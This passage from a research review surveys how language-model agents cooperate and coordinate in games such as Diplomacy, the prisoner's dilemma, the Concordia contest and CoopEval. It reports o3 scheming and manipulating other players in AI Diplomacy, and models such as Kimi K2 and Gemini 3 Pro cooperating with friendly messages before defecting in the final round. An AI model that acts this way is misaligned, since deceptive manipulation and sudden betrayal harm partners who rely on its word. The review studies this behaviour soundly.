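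OpenAI's o3 usually built a large army while staying on good terms with the other players. In games without negotiation, it scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2 (p = 0.021). With negotiation, its lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.79). The study suggests that o3 does better when agreements don't constrain it. That is possible, but with 20 games per model, the difference between the two leads could also be due to chance. The fixed opponents make scores easier to compare, but each model met only one kind of unfamiliar player.

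Every, a company that released a version of the game called AI Diplomacy, reports that o3 schemed and manipulated other models, while Anthropic's Claude often chose peace over victory. These are the developer's impressions, not measurements, but they suggest that a low score may reflect a model's goals as well as its skill.

Tests of language models in Diplomacy don't always pose the same problem. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) divides the countries among two to five agents, so one agent may control several. With only two agents, the game becomes an ordinary two-player contest with no potential allies. *DipLLM* (2025) keeps the one-against-six test and compares a specially trained language model with Cicero in no-press games. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to classify the tactics in players' messages and relates those tactics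 to success in the game.

### A version that rewards peace

*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) changes the players' goal to finishing the game with as many points as possible. Each year, a player earns a point for every supply centre that is not maintaining a unit. A player with five centres earns four points a year with only one unit, but none with five. The game is no longer zero-sum, because everyone earns more if everyone disarms, but a player who disarms alone is easy to conquer.

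The paper analyses equilibria in which all players disarm, and bargaining over how to divide the gains. Its agents, based on language models such as GPT-4, achieved high welfare when playing with copies of themselves, and welfare was higher when they communicated more. However, one or two exploiters placed among them could take advantage of their willingness to disarm, so good results in self-play did not mean that the agents could protect themselves from a hostile newcomer.

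## Language-model agents among strangers: the Concordia contest and later tests

Many of the agents described so far learned a game from scratch, so their conventions were arbitrary results of training. A language model is trained on a large amount of human writing before it plays its first game, so it may already share conventions with people and with other companies' models trained on much of the same text. For example, a model trained on discussions of Hanabi could start with the human players' custom of hinting playable cards.

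Training on the same text can't remove a conflict of interest between language models. Two models may both have learned that people often take turns in Bach or Stravinsky, and each may still keep choosing the action that favours it. In the prisoner's dilemma, both can identify the cooperative action and still gain by defecting. This suggests that language models should do well with strangers when their interests coincide, and that their results should be less predictable when their interests conflict.

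The partners in the tests below are mostly other companies' models, simple programs or people. They are new in that the tested models did not train with them in these games, although the training text will have included a lot about the prisoner's dilemma.

### Matching answers without talking

A matching question is like the lever game with labels on the levers. Several players choose from the same list of answers, and any two who choose the same one succeed. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) took 28 such questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The three instructions were to pick any answer, to guess what another person would pick, or to try to match.

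If $m_j$ of $n$ players choose answer $j$, the chance that two players drawn at random have matched is

$$CI=\sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Multiplying the chance of a match by the number of possible answers gives a score that averages 1 when everyone chooses at random. For example, if there are five possible answers, and six of ten players choose one while the other four choose another, the chance of a match is 0.47 and the score is 2.3.

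When the instruction was just to pick an answer, the models matched more often than people did. Under the other two instructions, they kept up with people on the Amsterdam questions but fell clearly behind on the Nottingham ones. The first result shows that the models resemble one another more than people do, but it is weak evidence about coordination because nobody was trying to match.

The main comparison pooled seven models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. Models from a single family matched considerably more often. A company that tests its agent only with closely related models will therefore overestimate how well the agent coordinates with strangers.

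On the Nottingham questions, the models tended to choose whichever answer was central in some way, while people drew on a wider range of cues, including cultural ones. Asking the models for the answer that would stand out most to people made little difference, but when asked for the most culturally relevant answer, they did as well as people or better. The models could evidently follow human conventions, but did so only when prompted. The prompt may work less well with people from elsewhere, since the comparison used particular groups of participants.

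GPT-oss-120B matched no more often at higher reasoning settings, and sometimes less often. Its long deliberations often ended in an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first answer on the list. The answers could appear in a different order in each run, so two copies following that rule could easily choose different answers.

Aharon and colleagues also tested a game with some conflict, the Bargaining Table. Two players privately assign each disk on a board to themselves or to the other player. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. The researchers paired GPT-oss with students' recorded choices. With the basic prompt, the 20-billion-parameter version averaged 28.5 points and its human partners averaged 18.8. The 120-billion-parameter version also averaged 28.5, but its partners averaged 32.0. Almost all the benefit of the larger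 model went to the partner, so a score based only on the agent's own return would not have shown it.

### Stubbornness in two repeated games

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* shows that the same habit can help an agent in one game and hurt it in another. In the experiments, GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 played ten-round games with the actions labelled F and J.

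In the prisoner's dilemma, each player scored 8 if both cooperated and 5 if both defected, while a lone defector scored 10 and the cooperator nothing. One of GPT-4's partners was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated from then on. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in all the others. In Bach or Stravinsky, if both players chose the same concert, the one who preferred it scored 10 and the other 7. GPT-4 played a program that alternated between the two concerts, and always chose its own favourite.

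| Game and partner | GPT-4's points | Points from being accommodating |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, after the partner's one defection | 90 in nine rounds | 72 |
| Bach or Stravinsky, with a partner that alternates | 50 in ten rounds | 85 |

Refusing to forgive was profitable only because this partner, unlike tit for tat, never retaliated. In Bach or Stravinsky, stubbornness harmed both players.

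GPT-4 could predict the alternating partner's moves but didn't act on its predictions. When asked for the partner's next move, it was right from the fifth round on, and as an observer of someone else's game it was right from the third. When the researchers had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own, it started taking turns from the fifth round. They then tested both versions with 195 people. In Bach or Stravinsky, people coordinated more often and scored higher with the version that predicted first. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly but people's scores did not change significantly.

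The same paper also covered a wider set of 144 two-by-two games. GPT-4 earned 99% of the maximum in games with an outcome that suited both players, but only 80% in games like Bach or Stravinsky. Part of that gap arises because the maximum assumes a partner who always gives way, so two players who took turns perfectly for payoffs of 10 and 7 would each earn only 85%.

Knowing that people take turns in Bach or Stravinsky is apparently not enough to make a model do so. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 was coordinating almost perfectly by the end of the repeated game and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

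The broadest test, Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games with one another and with fixed strategies such as tit for tat. Coordination scores ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85, though even the highest leaves a good many failures. Cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma varied much more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These results fit the idea that training on shared text gives models similar ways of coordinating but doesn't determine how they treat a partner they could exploit.

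### How the Concordia contest worked

These games have two actions and a payoff table. In the successor to the Melting Pot contest, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, language models instead had to work out from a story what cooperation meant. The contest used Concordia, a text-based simulator. An agent describes its intended action in ordinary language, and another language model, the game master, decides what happens and tells the players what they observe.

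Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe the five settings and the demands that the organisers expected each to make:

| Setting | Situation | Expected demands |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and stag hunt | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, following conventions |
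| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favourites choose a pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Haggling | Fruit merchants negotiate prices | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers gain if enough of them strike, but each loses wages by striking | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
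| State Formation | Two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance, and their elders must also satisfy their own villagers | Negotiation, persuasion |

All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters. Teams submitted only the code around it, which could store memories, do calculations and choose the prompts sent to the model before each action. Using a single model kept richer teams from buying an advantage and made the designs easier to compare. The simulator gave each character its own memories and personality, which the teams did not know in advance, so an agent had to be able to play whichever character it received.

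For two months, teams could submit an agent once a day and see how it scored in public scenarios. The final evaluation used 14 hidden scenarios in the same five settings, with different times, places, numbers of players and background players. As in Melting Pot, the tested agents were sometimes the majority and sometimes visitors. The organisers chose most of the scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains for both sides. They also included some uncooperative partners to see whether agents could protect themselves. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents.

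### What lowered the scores

Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 was the lowest possible in each scenario and 1 the highest. The average agent scored 0.426. In one scenario the average was close to 0.9, but in most it was below 0.5. Even a poor agent may score well above the theoretical minimum, so the overall average should not be read as the share of possible cooperation that agents achieved. A baseline called the rational agent is a better comparison. Fifteen of the 25 entries ranked above it on Elo ratings, but only five were clearly better in the statistical analysis.

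The organisers fixed the list of demands before the contest, so they couldn't adjust it to fit the results. The demands to persuade, follow conventions, negotiate, discourage antisocial behaviour and coordinate each lowered an average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

Although the labels were fixed in advance, only Reality Show had the label for following conventions, and only Pub Coordination had the one for coordination. The lower scores could therefore have come from something else about those settings. Comparing agents within the same settings gives somewhat better evidence. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their ability to persuade, while the worst agents were particularly weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

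The top five entries and the baseline then played one another:

| Agent | Rank in the hidden scenarios | Rank among the finalists |
|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 6 |
| Fluffyagent | 2 | 2 |
| Super agent | 3 | 4 |
| Cgcal | 4 | 1 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 5 | 3 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 16 | 5 |

MegaMind, which chose among several "expert" personalities to suit the situation, fell from first place to last by Elo rating. Under three other ranking methods it placed fourth among the finalists, still well behind the leaders. The eventual winner, Cgcal, looked for common ground with other agents while tracking its own expected profit. The order of the finalists depended on which strangers they met.

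Two other teams tried to have their agents recognise copies of themselves, much as the winners of the Melting Pot contest had done, but their entries came 20th and 23rd out of 26.

Several teams reported that their agents scored much lower in the final phase than in development. Smith and colleagues suggest that these agents may have overfitted to the public scenarios, which is plausible after two months of daily feedback. But they do not report the size of the drop, and the hidden scenarios may have been harder. Some teams complained that a change to the evaluation model during the contest had disrupted their comparisons.

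Many of the failures came from the underlying model, Gemma 2, which lost track of goals, produced irrelevant text, and sometimes chose actions that contradicted its statements. The contest compared ways of building an agent around one small model from 2024, and its results do not show what current models can do.

### Rules that make cooperation worthwhile

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the older GPT-4o and several newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and, in most of the tests, had it play with every possible combination of partners, including copies of itself. The models played four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3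 and the other player gets 0.

In a single round, the newer models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in a public goods game, where it contributed only about a fifth of the time. The researchers then added rules that make cooperation an equilibrium even for selfish players:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and can see the last three rounds.
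- **Reputation:** players change partners every round but can see what a new partner did recently. A longer version also shows the records of the partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator act for them. Suppose that the mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then earns 2 if the partner delegates too, where defecting independently would earn 1, and it is never worse than defecting.
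- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a lone defector must pay the cooperator 2, cooperating earns 2 whatever the partner does, while defecting earns 1.

The models had to propose the terms for mediation and contracts themselves and vote on them. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The last column shows results for a simulated population in which higher-scoring models become more common.

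| Rule | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection removes models that cooperate badly, so the last column doesn't show that the original mixture learned to cooperate. The first column is a better guide to how an agent would fare with strangers from a mixed population.

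Reputation, the rule designed for players who keep meeting new partners, worked worst. The models defected 80–100% of the time against a partner who had defected in its last round. That partner may have defected only to punish somebody else, so retaliation can spread through the population. More surprisingly, the models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. The longer record didn't improve the results, although it could have helped the models tell punishment from exploitation.

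Contracts raised the average payoff, but some models gained more than others. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without payments, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too generous under contracts.

In these tests, newer models cooperated less when nothing rewarded cooperation, but they were generally better at using rules that rewarded it. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating to the mediator was best and still chose at random "to stay unpredictable". Reasoning made little difference to Gemini's overall performance. It did not guarantee coordination either, since GPT-5.2, which used a low level of reasoning, often failed to choose stag in the stag hunt.

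### Whether stronger models cooperate more

Cooperation rates in Affonso's results follow no single trend. Among Anthropic's models, the small Haiku versions cooperated about 40% of the time and the larger ones about 70%. Google's rate rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but those models also differ in size, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. Affonso concludes that the developer predicts cooperation better than size or reasoning ability does. But rates vary so widely within Google and OpenAI that a new partner who knows only the developer can predict little about a particular model.

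Claude's high cooperation rates seem to conflict with *CoopEval*, where Claude defected in single-round games. The tests used different versions of Claude, and most of the cooperation Affonso observed came in ten-round games, where a partner can reciprocate. But reciprocity can't explain why Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. *CoopEval*'s instruction to maximise one's own points may explain some of the difference.

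Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games in each of the first nine rounds, then defected in every game in the tenth. Its earlier play would have misled a partner who used it to predict the last round.

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, looked for warning signs of such a change in what models say and in the reasons they give. They tested 11 models and 50 people in 24 games, with and without conversation. The models played one another as well as simple programs such as tit for tat. Each received separate scores for its behaviour, its stated reasoning and its messages. These are the averages in the hardest group of games, which involve hidden information or hidden roles:

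| Player | Behaviour | Stated reasoning | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3, default setting | 83 | 84 | 81 |
| Gemini 3, thinking enabled | 82 | 90 | 68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no thinking | 76 | 76 | 75 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 78 | 94 | 58 |
| GPT-5.1 | 86 | 86 | 84 |
| GPT-5 pro | 82 | 92 | 67 |
| People | 81 | 78 | 85 |

The reasoning versions scored higher for stated reasoning and much lower for communication, while their behaviour scores hardly changed or fell slightly. The Gemini comparison is especially useful because both rows use the same underlying model. But the behaviour score combines measures such as payoffs, wins and cooperation, so we can't tell from it whether reasoning made the models more cooperative.

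Xie and colleagues also conclude that people are more consistent across the three scores than the models are. The averages above don't support this for the best models, since people's scores span 7 points and GPT-5.1's span less than 3. The model that judged the reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5, was also one of the 11 contestants, though the researchers report that a different judge gave similar results.

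In one of their examples, Kimi K2 Thinking played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.1, cooperating for nine and defecting in the last. On a scale of 0 to 100, the judge rated the self-interest in Kimi's stated reasons at 34 in the first three rounds, 63 in the next six and 94 in the last. Kimi's messages stayed friendly for the first nine rounds, but its commitments became weaker. Stated reasons may not reflect how a model reaches a decision, and a stranger usually can't read them. The weakening commitments, however, were visible to GPT-5.1 during the game.
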